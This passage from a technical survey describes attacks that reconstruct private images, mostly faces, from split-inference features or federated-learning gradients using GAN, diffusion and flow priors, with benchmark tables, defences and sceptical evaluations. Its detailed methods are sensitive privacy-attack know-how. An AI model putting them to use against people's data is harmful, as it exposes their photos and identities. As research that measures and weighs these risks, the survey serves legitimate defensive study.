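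If no latent code produces the victim's face exactly, the attacker can give up part of the generator and adjust the numbers inside it. Daras, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediate Layer Optimization for Inverse Problems using Deep Generative Models*, proposed doing this one layer at a time for image reconstruction in general. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, built a similar search into an attack called Progressive Feature Optimization, or PFO:

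1. The attacker samples many latent codes and optimises them in $\mathcal{Z}$ with the same penalties as GLASS. The attacker then converts the result to style vectors and optimises those.
2. The generator's first block turns these vectors into an array of numbers, $a_1^0$. The attacker now adjusts this array directly, along with the style vectors, until the image that the remaining blocks make from it has features close to $z$.
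3. The second block turns the adjusted array into a new one, $a_2^0$, and the attacker repeats the process with the blocks that are left.
4. After the last adjustment, the final block produces the image.

At stage $i$, with $G_{>i}$ for the remaining blocks, the attacker solves

$$\min_{a_i,\, w_i} \left\| f(G_{>i}(a_i, w_i)) - z \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(G_{>i}(a_i, w_i)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left\| a_i - a_i^0 \right\|_1 \le r_i .$$

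The same limit applies to changes in the style vectors. The array must stay within an $\ell_1$ ball, so the absolute changes to its numbers can add up to at most $r_i$. With a radius of 2, for example, the search could change one number by 2 or 200 numbers by 0.01 each. Without this limit, the attacker would gradually lose the benefit of the generator, because the last few blocks alone can produce many images that are not faces. Daras and colleagues proved that a small radius also improves the error bound for the related problem of recovering a signal from a limited number of measurements.

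The constraint was essential at deeper splits. At the second of three split points, Qiu and colleagues obtained an LPIPS of 0.168 without opening the generator, 0.207 after opening it without the constraint, and 0.118 after opening it with the constraint. Opening the generator therefore made the images perceptually worse unless the constraint was added. At the first split point, opening the generator helped even without the constraint, presumably because the features were detailed enough to guide the search.

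### Shifted data, larger images and black-box access

The next table gives PSNR in decibels, then LPIPS, for the same kind of attractiveness classifier and 64-by-64 CelebA faces. FFHQ is a separate collection of face photos that differs from CelebA in alignment and variety. The black-box versions search with CMA, which needs no gradients. It tries batches of codes and shifts later batches towards the codes that match best.

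| Attack | Public photos | Access | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse network | CelebA | black-box | 25.1 / 0.241 | 23.0 / 0.279 | 20.8 / 0.292 |
| GLASS | CelebA | white-box | 29.3 / 0.090 | 25.5 / 0.146 | 20.3 / 0.239 |
| PFO | CelebA | white-box | 33.1 / 0.048 | 27.4 / 0.118 | 21.8 / 0.223 |
| GLASS | FFHQ | white-box | 27.9 / 0.123 | 23.4 / 0.210 | 17.9 / 0.336 |
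| PFO | FFHQ | white-box | 31.9 / 0.066 | 24.9 / 0.186 | 18.9 / 0.318 |
| GLASS | CelebA | black-box | 18.4 / 0.268 | 16.7 / 0.312 | 13.4 / 0.371 |
| PFO | CelebA | black-box | 19.3 / 0.261 | 17.5 / 0.287 | 14.3 / 0.357 |

PFO beat GLASS in every setting, but Qiu and colleagues did not test GLASS++. Their three split points seem to match blocks 2 to 4 in Li and colleagues' tests, judging by the scores of the older attacks. GLASS++ scored 31.6, 26.6 and 23.2 dB at those blocks, so PFO was better at the first two and GLASS++ at the deepest, although the two papers may have used different photos.

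Switching the generator's training data from CelebA to FFHQ lowered PFO's reconstruction quality by 1.2 dB at the first split point and 2.9 dB at the third. GLASS showed a similar pattern. The larger drop at the third split point is consistent with the attacker relying more on the prior at deep splits. At that point, the inverse network trained on CelebA beat both attacks that used FFHQ. Its public photos were more suitable, so the comparison mainly shows that a powerful generator does not make up for poorly matched data.

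Li and colleagues found a comparable loss for GLASS++ at block 3. LPIPS rose from 0.128 to 0.211, SSIM fell from 0.833 to 0.727, and PSNR fell from 26.6 to 24.0 dB. Adjusting the generator's weights at the end of the search recovered only 0.3 dB.

In the black-box setting, Qiu and colleagues say PFO performs best, but they compare it only with GLASS. The inverse network also needs only queries, and in their main results it beats black-box PFO by about 6 dB at every split point. An attacker who has suitable photos and can send enough queries should train an inverse network instead.

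An attacker with no query access can run GLASS on a shadow model. At block 2, Li and colleagues reached an SSIM of 0.392 this way, compared with 0.152 for the inverse network. However, they also improved the shadow model by starting from weights trained on public data, so the generator may account for only part of the gain.

Qiu and colleagues also attacked larger photos (224 by 224 pixels), with a ResNet-152 as the target, CelebA faces as the private data and a generator trained on FFHQ. PFO reached an SSIM of 0.711 at the first split point, compared with 0.589 for GLASS, and 0.560 at the third, compared with 0.494. Its PSNR at the third was only 16.0 dB, compared with 15.8 dB for GLASS. These tests changed the network, the image size and the generator's data together, so we can't tell from them how much harder large images are to reconstruct. The MSE and PSNR values are also inconsistent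 with each other, which makes the absolute scores hard to trust.

Pictures of varied objects remained difficult to reconstruct. When the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 and the private images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, PFO reached an SSIM of 0.362 at the first split point and only 0.162 at the third. Objects vary far more in shape and position than aligned faces do, so a single latent space covers them less well.

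### Plausible details and the wrong person

The main objection to these attacks is that a generator can produce only what it has learned, perhaps with small adjustments. If the features don't show the shape of a victim's nose, the generator will still produce a nose that looks as real as the rest of the face.

By starting the search from different random codes, Menon and colleagues found several clearly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture. They also enlarged pictures from 16 by 16 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each original pixel became 4,096 new ones. The results had a better NIQE realism score than real photos, 2.47 against 3.90. Nearly all the detail that produced that score must have come from the generator.

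The faces a generator produces depend on the faces it was trained on. Menon and colleagues noticed a racial bias in their results and cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces that StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black. Changing the search radius or trying more starting points did not remove the bias, so they attribute it largely to the generator. The search still found a matching face for 79% of Black people's photos and 90% of Latino people's, compared with 83% of white people's. However, a match means only that the generated face reproduces the input picture when shrunk, so it can still show someone of another race.

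For GLASS, the public and private photos showed different people, so StyleGAN could not have reproduced the victims' faces from its training data. At shallow splits, where SSIM exceeded 0.9, the details that made the reconstructions accurate must have come from the features. But neither Li and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues measured whether a face recogniser would identify the victim. At deep splits, we can't tell from their similarity scores whether the face belongs to the victim or to somebody who looks a bit like them.

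Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyFace*, did measure identity, although they tested decoders instead of latent-space searches. They checked whether each reconstruction passed as a face, and then whether an independent recogniser picked the right person from a gallery. One test used features partly scrambled by a defence called FracFace. With an ordinary decoder, 60% of the reconstructions passed as faces, and the recogniser identified the victim in 96% of those. With a generative decoder based on FIA-Flow, 89% passed as faces, but the recogniser identified the victim in only 59% of those.

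The generative decoder made many more convincing faces than the ordinary decoder, but it did not identify more victims. It returned the right person in 53% of all reconstructions, compared with 58% for the ordinary decoder, and a convincing face of the wrong person in 36%, compared with 2%. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the generative training may not account for the entire difference.

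DecoyFace is a defence that deliberately produces such errors by mixing another person's features into the victim's. With this defence, over 99% of the reconstructions passed as faces, but the recogniser identified the victim in 2.9% of those from the ordinary decoder and 0.7% of those from the generative one.

An attacker without the original photo could repeat the search from several starting codes and compare the results. Details that change from run to run probably come from the generator, while those that stay the same are more likely to come from the features. This test can fail when the generator's training photos lacked variety. If nearly all the faces it can produce are white, for instance, every run may return the same wrong skin colour.

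## Generators and decoders that work from shared gradients

In federated learning, clients send the server gradients instead of features. The server knows the shared model, so it can calculate the gradient that any guessed image would produce. It can then search a pretrained generator for an image whose gradient matches the client's, much as GLASS and PFO search for one with matching features. For some networks, the server can recover the input by division, without searching.

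### Dividing one gradient by another

Take a fully connected layer, or dense layer, with a bias. Its $i$-th output is $o_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$. Let $e_i$ be the error signal, which is how fast the loss $\ell$ changes when $o_i$ changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = e_i\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = e_i .$$

Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient cancels the error signal $e_i$ and leaves the input. With $x = (0.2, 0.8)$ and an error signal of 0.5, the client sends $(0.1, 0.4)$ for the weights and $0.5$ for the bias, and the server divides to recover $(0.2, 0.8)$. This works as long as at least one output has a non-zero error signal.

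Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the input to a dense layer can be recovered from its gradient, wherever the layer sits in the network. If every layer is dense, the private input can be recovered exactly. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutions, but most end with a dense layer, whose input is the network's last set of features. One image's gradient therefore gives the server the same features as split inference with a very late split, along with the gradients of all the earlier layers.

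The last layer's gradient also reveals the label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal for each class is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class, so only the correct class has a negative signal. For example, if the model predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1.

Batches make the division much less useful. Suppose a second input, $(0.6, 0.4)$, has an error signal of 0.3 at the same output. The weight gradients add up to $(0.28, 0.52)$ and the bias gradients to 0.8, so dividing gives the server $(0.35, 0.65)$, a blend of the two inputs. Other rows give different blends, also in unknown proportions. *GUIDE* (2025) describes an attack, CPA, that treats this as a problem of separating mixed signals, like voices on one recording. CPA first recovers each example's features from the blends and then searches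 for the images.

### Matching gradients without a generator

Convolutions don't allow such a simple division, so *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) searches for the image instead. Let $F(x)$ be the gradient the shared model produces for a guessed image $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient the client sent. The attacker starts from noise and adjusts $x$, and in this paper also the label, to minimise $\|F(x) - g\|^2$. For a batch, the attacker adjusts several images at once and compares their average gradient with $g$.

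Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a total variation penalty:

$$\min_x \; 1 - \frac{\langle F(x), g\rangle}{\|F(x)\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x).$$

They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries information about the image. The table gives their average PSNR in decibels on 100 CIFAR-10 photos, one photo per gradient.

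| Search | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 46.3 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Direction only | 18.0 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 14.0 |

The older search reconstructed images nearly perfectly from the small untrained network it was designed for, but failed on the other networks. Geiping and colleagues' search scored almost 6 dB lower on the trained ResNet than on the untrained one, although they thought the images from the trained network looked better.

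The trained network also acted as a kind of prior. Reconstructions of ImageNet photos shifted towards typical members of the class. One bird had bluer feathers than in the original photo, and some animals appeared in a different place or twice. So details in a reconstruction can come from other people's pictures even when the attacker has no generator.

### GIAS: adjusting the code, then the generator

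A gradient usually contains more numbers than the image, but that doesn't guarantee that only one image matches it. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that two different inputs can have the same gradient even in a large model. A generator narrows the set of candidates. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the attacker might search over 100 latent numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values, and nearly every candidate will look like a picture.

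Their attack, GIAS (gradient inversion in alternative spaces), has two stages. It first finds latent codes $u_1, \dots, u_B$ for the $B$ images in the batch by minimising

$$d\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} F(G_\theta(u_j)),\; g\right),$$

where $d$ compares gradient directions and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. This quickly produces plausible pictures but then stalls, because the generator can't produce the exact images. GIAS therefore freezes the codes, makes a separate copy of the generator for each image and adjusts the copies' weights on the same loss. Jeon and colleagues search in this order because adjusting the weights too early would throw away the benefit of the small search space.

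The GIAS experiments used ImageNet photos shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of four, with a ResNet-18 as the shared model and a StyleGAN2 trained on ImageNet as the generator.

| What the attacker adjusts | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 | 0.254 | 0.438 |
| Latent codes | 14.27 | 0.311 | 0.323 |
| Weights of an untrained generator | 14.70 | 0.352 | 0.512 |
| Codes, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.390 | 0.302 |

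An untrained generator achieved half of the gain in PSNR, because its architecture favours image-like outputs. Pretraining mattered much more for LPIPS. *GI-NAS* (2024) builds on the effect of architecture, arguing that attackers often lack a suitable pretrained generator. It searches for the untrained architecture that best suits each attack.

Jeon and colleagues also showed that an attacker can learn the generator from the gradients. They collected gradients that 200 clients computed on small face photos over four rounds. Their method, GIML, repeatedly finds the latent codes that best match a few of these gradients, then adjusts one shared generator to improve the match. Over time, the generator learned to produce faces. The attacker then used it to reconstruct the individual photos, whereas a participant who trains a generator against the shared classifier gets class representatives. The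 learned generator worked better than one trained on CIFAR-10, which failed completely on faces when the attacker searched only its latent codes.

### GGL: applying the defence to the guess

Clients can degrade a gradient before sending it, for example by deleting its smallest entries. An ordinary search then compares the full gradient of a guess with a damaged one, and even the right image won't match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, correct for this in their attack, GGL, by applying the same damage $T$ to the guess:

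$$\min_u \; \left\| T(F(G(u))) - g \right\|^2 + \lambda R(u).$$

The penalty $R$ is the same kind as in GLASS. The attacker can often estimate $T$ from $g$. If 90% of the entries are zero, the client probably deleted 90% of them. If the client shortens each layer's gradient to a maximum length, the attacker can infer that maximum from the length of the gradient received. The attacker can't account for random noise this way, because they don't know which noise the client drew.

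Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct single images from the gradients of an untrained ResNet-18. They used a DCGAN, a simple generator, for 32-by-32 faces and BigGAN, which generates pictures of a requested class, for 224-by-224 ImageNet photos. On ImageNet, following the loss's gradient through BigGAN recovered only the class (PSNR 2.4 dB). CMA, the gradient-free search that PFO's black-box version also uses, reached 5.7 dB. They used CMA for all the tests below, where results are listed as PSNR, then LPIPS.

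| Attack and data | Noise | Clipping | 90% of entries deleted | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, faces | 3.1 / 0.826 | 12.7 / 0.300 | 3.9 / 0.798 | 4.6 / 0.801 |
| GGL, faces | 11.1 / 0.191 | 11.2 / 0.167 | 11.1 / 0.162 | 10.1 / 0.256 |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | 5.1 / 0.868 | 8.4 / 0.748 | 5.2 / 0.881 | 4.3 / 0.870 |
| GGL, ImageNet | 5.7 / 0.592 | 6.5 / 0.559 | 6.7 / 0.517 | 6.0 / 0.569 |

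Soteria deletes the parts of one dense layer's input that would most help an attacker. Clipping changes only the gradient's length, so it didn't stop the older search.

GGL's scores barely change from one defence to the next, which could mean that it defeats all of them or that the gradient contributes little to its pictures. The second explanation seems to account for a good part of the ImageNet results. The attacker reads the label from the last layer and uses BigGAN to generate an image of that class, so they can get a sharp picture of the right breed of dog without any further information about the photo. In one example, the photo showed a person with a Bernese mountain dog, and the person was missing from the reconstruction. In another, the reconstructed object faced a different way from the original.

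The ImageNet PSNR of 6 dB is also very low, meaning that a typical pixel is off by half the range from black to white. A later rerun on smaller ImageNet pictures put GGL at about 12.8 dB under the same defences. Scaling the pixels to [−1,1] without adjusting the PSNR formula could explain most of that gap, but 12.8 dB is still hardly better than a plain grey picture would score.

The faces are better evidence of a leak. Li and colleagues report that GGL doesn't reproduce the exact face but gets the gender, hair, skin colour, pose and background colour right. Gender was the training label, so the attacker already had it. The other attributes can't come from the label, though the paper doesn't measure how often GGL gets them right.

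### GIFD: searching inside the generator

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out that rerun in *GIFD*. Their attack addresses GGL's main weakness, which is that it can return only what the generator produces from a latent code. After searching for a latent code, GIFD optimizes the generator's intermediate features block by block within an $\ell_1$ limit. PFO later did the same, but GIFD's loss compares gradients instead of features.

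After each block, GIFD records how well the image's gradient matches $g$, and it returns the image with the best match. But when Fang and colleagues searched too many blocks, the gradient loss kept falling while the images became less like the originals. On separate test images, stopping after nine of BigGAN's twelve inner layers and four of StyleGAN2's seven gave the best PSNR.

They compared the attacks on 64-by-64 images, again with an untrained ResNet-18, and computed each gradient from a single image. Each attack had four attempts, and they kept the one with the lowest gradient loss, which a real attacker could also do. The table gives PSNR, then LPIPS.

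| Attack | ImageNet | Faces (FFHQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues (no generator) | 17.1 / 0.308 | 15.4 / 0.417 |
| GGL | 13.4 / 0.368 | 15.1 / 0.201 |
| GIAS | 17.5 / 0.254 | 20.2 / 0.127 |
| GIFD | 20.1 / 0.156 | 21.3 / 0.102 |

Without a defence, GGL did worse on ImageNet than a search with no generator. At shallow splits of vision transformers, GLASS similarly did worse than an attack without a pretrained generator. GIAS and GIFD avoid this problem by changing the generator. Generators helped more on faces, which vary less than ImageNet images.

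Fang and colleagues also tested the methods on paintings and cartoons, which the generators had not seen in training. For cartoons of ImageNet classes, GIFD beat GIAS by about 3.8 dB. For paintings, GIAS and GGL did worse than the search without a generator. These tests used only 15 pictures per style.

### Decoders trained on gradients

An attacker can also skip the search and train a decoder, because the server can compute as many gradients of public images as it likes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, did this with a plain three-layer network $r_\phi$. For a batch, the received sum has no order, so the loss compares the decoder's outputs with the originals in whichever order $\pi$ fits best:

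$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left\| r_\phi(g)_i - x_{\pi(i)} \right\|^2\right].$$

If clients use a defence, the attacker applies the same defence to the gradients used to train the decoder, which then learns to reconstruct inputs despite it. The table gives the MSE on CIFAR-10 without any defence. A uniformly grey image would have an MSE of about 0.064.

| Attack | LeNet, 1 image | LeNet, 4 images | ResNet-20, 1 image | ResNet-20, 4 images |
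|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| GIAS | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.086 |
| Trained decoder | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

GIAS was better on the small network, and the decoder was much better on ResNet-20. Some of the decoder's advantage may come from weak baselines, since Geiping and colleagues had reported a PSNR of 19.8 dB, or an MSE of roughly 0.01, on an untrained variant of ResNet-20.

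The decoder needs suitable public data, but not much of it. In tests on LeNet, 5,000 images worked nearly as well as 50,000. When Wu and colleagues trained the decoder only on classes that the clients didn't have, the error became very high. Adding just 250 images of the right classes largely fixed this. When they had no such images, adding synthetic ones with the frequency statistics of ordinary photos brought the error down to 0.015.

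The size of the gradient is a harder limit, because the decoder's input has one number for every weight in the shared model. In Wu and colleagues' setup, the language model BERT had about 86 million trainable weights, so a first decoder layer with 600 units would need about 52 billion weights. They therefore assign each gradient entry to a random bin and add up the entries in each bin, which shrank BERT's gradient to 1% of its length. The decoder still recovered 62% of the tokens in single sentences, compared with 8% for an earlier search method called TAG. Wu and colleagues tested at most four images or one text per gradient.

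Their most surprising result comes from a model that learns to predict the next word. A decoder trained on real text recovered 90% of the tokens, and one trained on random strings of words, sampled by frequency, recovered 91%. In this task the text is its own label, and labels are the easiest part of the data to recover from a gradient.

A decoder also fits only the model weights it was trained for. These change every round, so an attacker has to pick a round and train a decoder for it, which took about an hour and a half in the CIFAR-10 experiments. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), an evaluation of gradient attacks, describes a different design, FGLA, which extracts each image's features from the gradient and passes only those, instead of the whole gradient, to a trained generator.

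### Batches, local steps and secure aggregation

All three generator attacks look weaker with larger batches. Fang and colleagues measured PSNR on ImageNet for batches in which no two images shared a label:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.5 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| GGL | 12.8 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| GIAS | 17.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
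| GIFD | 20.6 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 |

Adding a second image to the batch lowered GIFD's reconstruction quality by almost 4 dB, and at 32 images its lead over GIAS was only 0.2 dB. But average quality can hide a serious leak. When Geiping and colleagues inverted the average gradient of 100 photos without a generator, most results were unrecognisable, but the objects in a few were easy to make out.

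Several local training steps do not necessarily prevent reconstruction. The attacker can simulate the client's steps on the guessed images and compare the resulting weight change with the one received. For a single photo, Geiping and colleagues found no loss of quality after 100 local steps. With eight photos, PSNR was 16.5 dB after one pass through the data and 16.6 dB after five, but it dropped to 14.7 dB when the client split the photos into mini-batches of two. These tests used a small untrained network and no generator. GGL and GIFD were tested with a single local step, so it is unclear how well they would work with more.

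When secure aggregation sums the gradients from 100 phones, each computed on one photo, the server faces the same reconstruction problem as with a batch of 100 photos. If it does recover a photo, it can't tell whose it is. None of these experiments shows that a generator can reconstruct inputs from the sums a large deployment would produce.

Repeated rounds help the attacker. In one of Jeon and colleagues' tests, a client held eight photos and used four chosen at random in each step. The reconstructions became more accurate as the attacker collected more gradients.

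### How far the attacks reach into real training

GIAS, GGL and GIFD all attacked a network with random weights, which a real client would see only at the very start of training. Doubts about such set-ups date back to at least 2021, when Huang, Gupta and colleagues found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions.

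Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed sceptical case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They gave a passive attacker favourable conditions: one image per gradient, one local step and known labels. They attacked five modern classifiers trained on full-size ImageNet photos. Only Swin-T, a vision transformer, leaked a partly recognisable picture. Two others leaked faint colours, and two gave little but noise. Swin-T's reconstruction also deteriorated sharply with two images in the batch, with SSIM falling from 0.387 to 0.108.

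Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Clients often share a running average of these statistics, with 90% of the weight on the server's previous value and 10% on the new batch, so the server can solve for the new batch's statistics. If a running mean moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's mean was $10 \times 0.53 - 9 \times 0.50 = 0.8$. Matching these exact statistics improved the reconstructions, but three object detectors trained in the normal way still resisted the attack.

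In another experiment, they started the search from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise, which is more help than any real prior could give. For three of five networks adapted to CIFAR-10, the result was only about as good as the starting point. If the gradient can't be used to improve such a good guess, it probably isn't enough for a generator to identify the right image among many realistic ones either.

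However, Valadi and colleagues did not test attacks with learned priors, and they say their conclusions don't extend to such attacks. They mention one, GradViT, which reconstructed full-size photos from vision transformers. The GradViT paper found these models more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Valadi and colleagues also tested each setting on only one image, and they warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could invert. Two 2025 USENIX Security papers that systematise this research, one by Du and colleagues and one by Carletti and colleagues, agree with them that early demonstrations overstated the practical risk.

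The case for alarm rests on how far the attacks have spread. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists work on large batches, text, and leaks that build up over several rounds. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies the latent-code search to vision transformers that clients fine-tune by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. GUIDE describes an attack that replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and uses the shared gradient to guide each step.

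An active server is a bigger worry than any of these. Geiping and colleagues note that a server could put a dense layer at the front of the network and recover the input by division. Wu and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that recover examples exactly from large batches. According to work that Valadi and colleagues cite, clients can detect such tampering only if they inspect the model or its gradients.

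The sceptics have the better evidence when the server is passive and the network is large and trained, at least for batches of several images. The attacks are a realistic threat to clients that train a small network on one or two images at a time, and to clients that accept any model the server sends.

Regulators already have to make this judgement. In a pilot, two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Their model used tables of patient data, while nearly all the evidence for and against these attacks comes from photos.

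## Diffusion and flow models as decoders

A pretrained GAN makes reconstructions more realistic, but it works well only for images like the ones it can produce. GLASS and PFO worked far better on aligned faces than on varied photos. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes two related weaknesses of GANs: they capture less of the variety in their training data than some other models do, and their training often collapses without carefully chosen settings. Diffusion models largely avoid both problems, and since 2024 attackers have used them and the closely related flow models to invert features.

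### Removing noise in small steps

Training a diffusion model starts with a photo $x$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, mixed in a known proportion:

$$x_a = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon .$$

The mixture is almost the clean photo when $a$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when $a$ is near 0. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the noise in it, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

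In flow matching, the network learns a direction of travel instead. The common version, called rectified flow, draws a random starting point $u_0$ and a real image $u_1$ and joins them with a straight line:

$$u_t = (1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1 .$$

The network $v$ takes only the point $u_t$ and the time $t$ as input, and it learns to predict the direction $u_1 - u_0$, again with squared error. Generation starts from a new random point and follows $v$ in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Lines from many pairs pass through the same point, so the network can learn only their average direction. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) proves that following these averages still produces the right distribution of images. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion as one way of building the paths.

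Squared error makes an ordinary decoder blur, but a flow model trained with it produces sharp images. The two-pixel picture shows why. Let $d$ be the right pixel minus the left one, so that (0,1) has $d=1$, (1,0) has $d=-1$ and the grey answer has $d=0$. The flow starts at a $d$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $t=0$ this value is independent of the destination, so the best prediction is the average of 1 and −1, and one full step would land on grey.

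Suppose that small steps have brought the flow to $d=0.4$ at $t=0.5$. About 83% of the lines through that point lead to 1, so the average destination is 0.66 and the flow moves up. As it moves closer to 1, the share of lines leading there grows, until the flow arrives at 1. Starting points on the other side of 0 end at −1. Half the outputs are therefore (0,1) and half are (1,0), with no grey outputs.

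A discriminator also makes a decoder output a realistic candidate, but the two have to be trained against each other, so each one's objective changes as the other is updated. Diffusion and flow losses have fixed targets, which makes training more stable.

Most of these attacks still rely on a discriminator indirectly, through Stable Diffusion. This model generates images in a compressed form. An encoder $\mathrm{Enc}$ shrinks each image to an array of numbers, its latent, and a decoder $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns latents back into images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the design, trained the encoder and decoder partly against a discriminator that judges small patches, to prevent blur. The attacker downloads them already trained.

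### Guidance and conditioning

An attacker can use the received features in this process through guidance or conditioning. Guidance steers an already trained diffusion model at every step. Dhariwal and Nichol steered towards a chosen class by adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for that class. An attacker instead steers to reduce the distance between the image's features and the received ones. Computing the gradient of this distance requires backpropagating through the client network, so the attacker needs its weights.

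Conditioning means training a model that receives the features as an extra input. This requires only pairs of images and features, which the attacker can collect through queries. Most of the computation happens once, during training, whereas guidance repeats its computation for every image. He and colleagues' black-box decoder and white-box search differ in the same way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, tested white-box and black-box access with a slightly different method. Their white-box attack adjusts the starting noise by running all 20 denoising steps and backpropagating the feature error through them. Their black-box attack trains a network to predict a suitable starting point from the features.

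They also gave the white-box attack a text hint. For features from layer 48 of ResNet-50, hints such as "blue sky" or "snow" raised the average SSIM from 0.03 to 0.54. They had picked photos with simple backgrounds, so part of the gain came directly from the hint. A model prompted with "snow" will get most of a snowy picture right. A more specific hint, about a yellow pickup by a road, did not help, because the model drew a truck of the wrong shape in the wrong place.

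### DRAG: steering Stable Diffusion

DRAG, which Lei, Chen and Chen presented at the ICML conference in 2025, is a guidance attack on large public vision models. White-box access is a realistic assumption for such models, because developers often use them unchanged. The attack starts from a random latent and works through 250 noise levels. At each one it does the following:

1. It estimates the finished latent from the current noisy latent $u_a$ in a single jump,
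$$\hat u = \frac{u_a - \sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon_\theta(u_a)}{\sqrt{a}},$$
and decodes it into an image. The client network was built for clean images, so its features for a noisy one would be unreliable.
2. It runs this image through the client network and compares each token with the matching token in the received features, using cosine distance.
3. It backpropagates the distance to the latent and smooths the resulting gradient with those from earlier steps.
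4. It takes a denoising step. Such a step normally adds some fresh random noise, and DRAG tilts this noise towards the gradient while keeping its length at the value the diffusion model expects. PULSE kept its latent codes on a sphere for the same reason.
5. It adds a little noise back and repeats the cycle, 16 times in all, before moving to the next level.

This adds up to 4,000 iterations and takes about 33 minutes. The table compares DRAG's LPIPS (lower is better) with the best of three older searches (rMLE, LM and GLASS) on two vision transformers.

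| Layers on the client | CLIP, best older search | CLIP, DRAG | DINOv2, best older search | DINOv2, DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 0.214 | 0.097 | 0.323 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.186 | 0.408 | 0.144 |

After three layers, a search without a pretrained generator still beats DRAG, as it beat GLASS. After all twelve, the older searches mostly fail, while DRAG returns recognisable photos. DRAG's lead at the deepest split was smaller on a convolutional version of CLIP (0.223 against 0.341). One reason may be that a vision transformer doesn't shrink its representation of the photo. The transformer version of CLIP turns a 224 by 224 pixel photo into 196 tokens of 768 numbers, as many numbers as the photo has pixel values, and keeps that size through the last layer.

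Lei and colleagues tested 30 photos, so small differences mean little, but those at layers 9 and 12 are large. When they replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedrooms, DRAG's LPIPS on CLIP rose from 0.097 to 0.394 at layer 9 and from 0.186 to 0.494 at layer 12. It still had the best scores at layer 12, but at layer 9 it was well behind LM, which uses no pretrained generator and scored 0.214. Lei and colleagues describe the attack as robust to this change, but the breadth of Stable Diffusion's training data evidently accounts for much of DRAG's success.

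A variant called DRAG++ adds a moderate amount of noise to the output of an ordinary trained decoder, then refines the result with DRAG. At layer 12 of CLIP, the decoder alone had the best structural similarity (a multi-scale SSIM of 0.744) but a poor LPIPS of 0.362. DRAG scored 0.674 and 0.186. DRAG++ scored 0.726 and 0.169, recovering most of the lost structural similarity and improving LPIPS further.

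DRAG did worse when the client shuffled its tokens at layer 12. A small classifier returned only 21% of the tokens to their correct positions, though its predictions were off by just 2.3 positions on average, and some reconstructions still showed key features of the photo. Leggio and colleagues later built SARA specifically for shuffled tokens like these.

*DecoyFace* cites DRAG and FIA-Flow as evidence that features are enough to recover identifiable faces. Neither attack's main results include a face-recognition test, so the claim goes further than those results support. *DecoyFace*'s own face-recognition tests are better evidence.

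### Training on pairs: DIA and FeatInv

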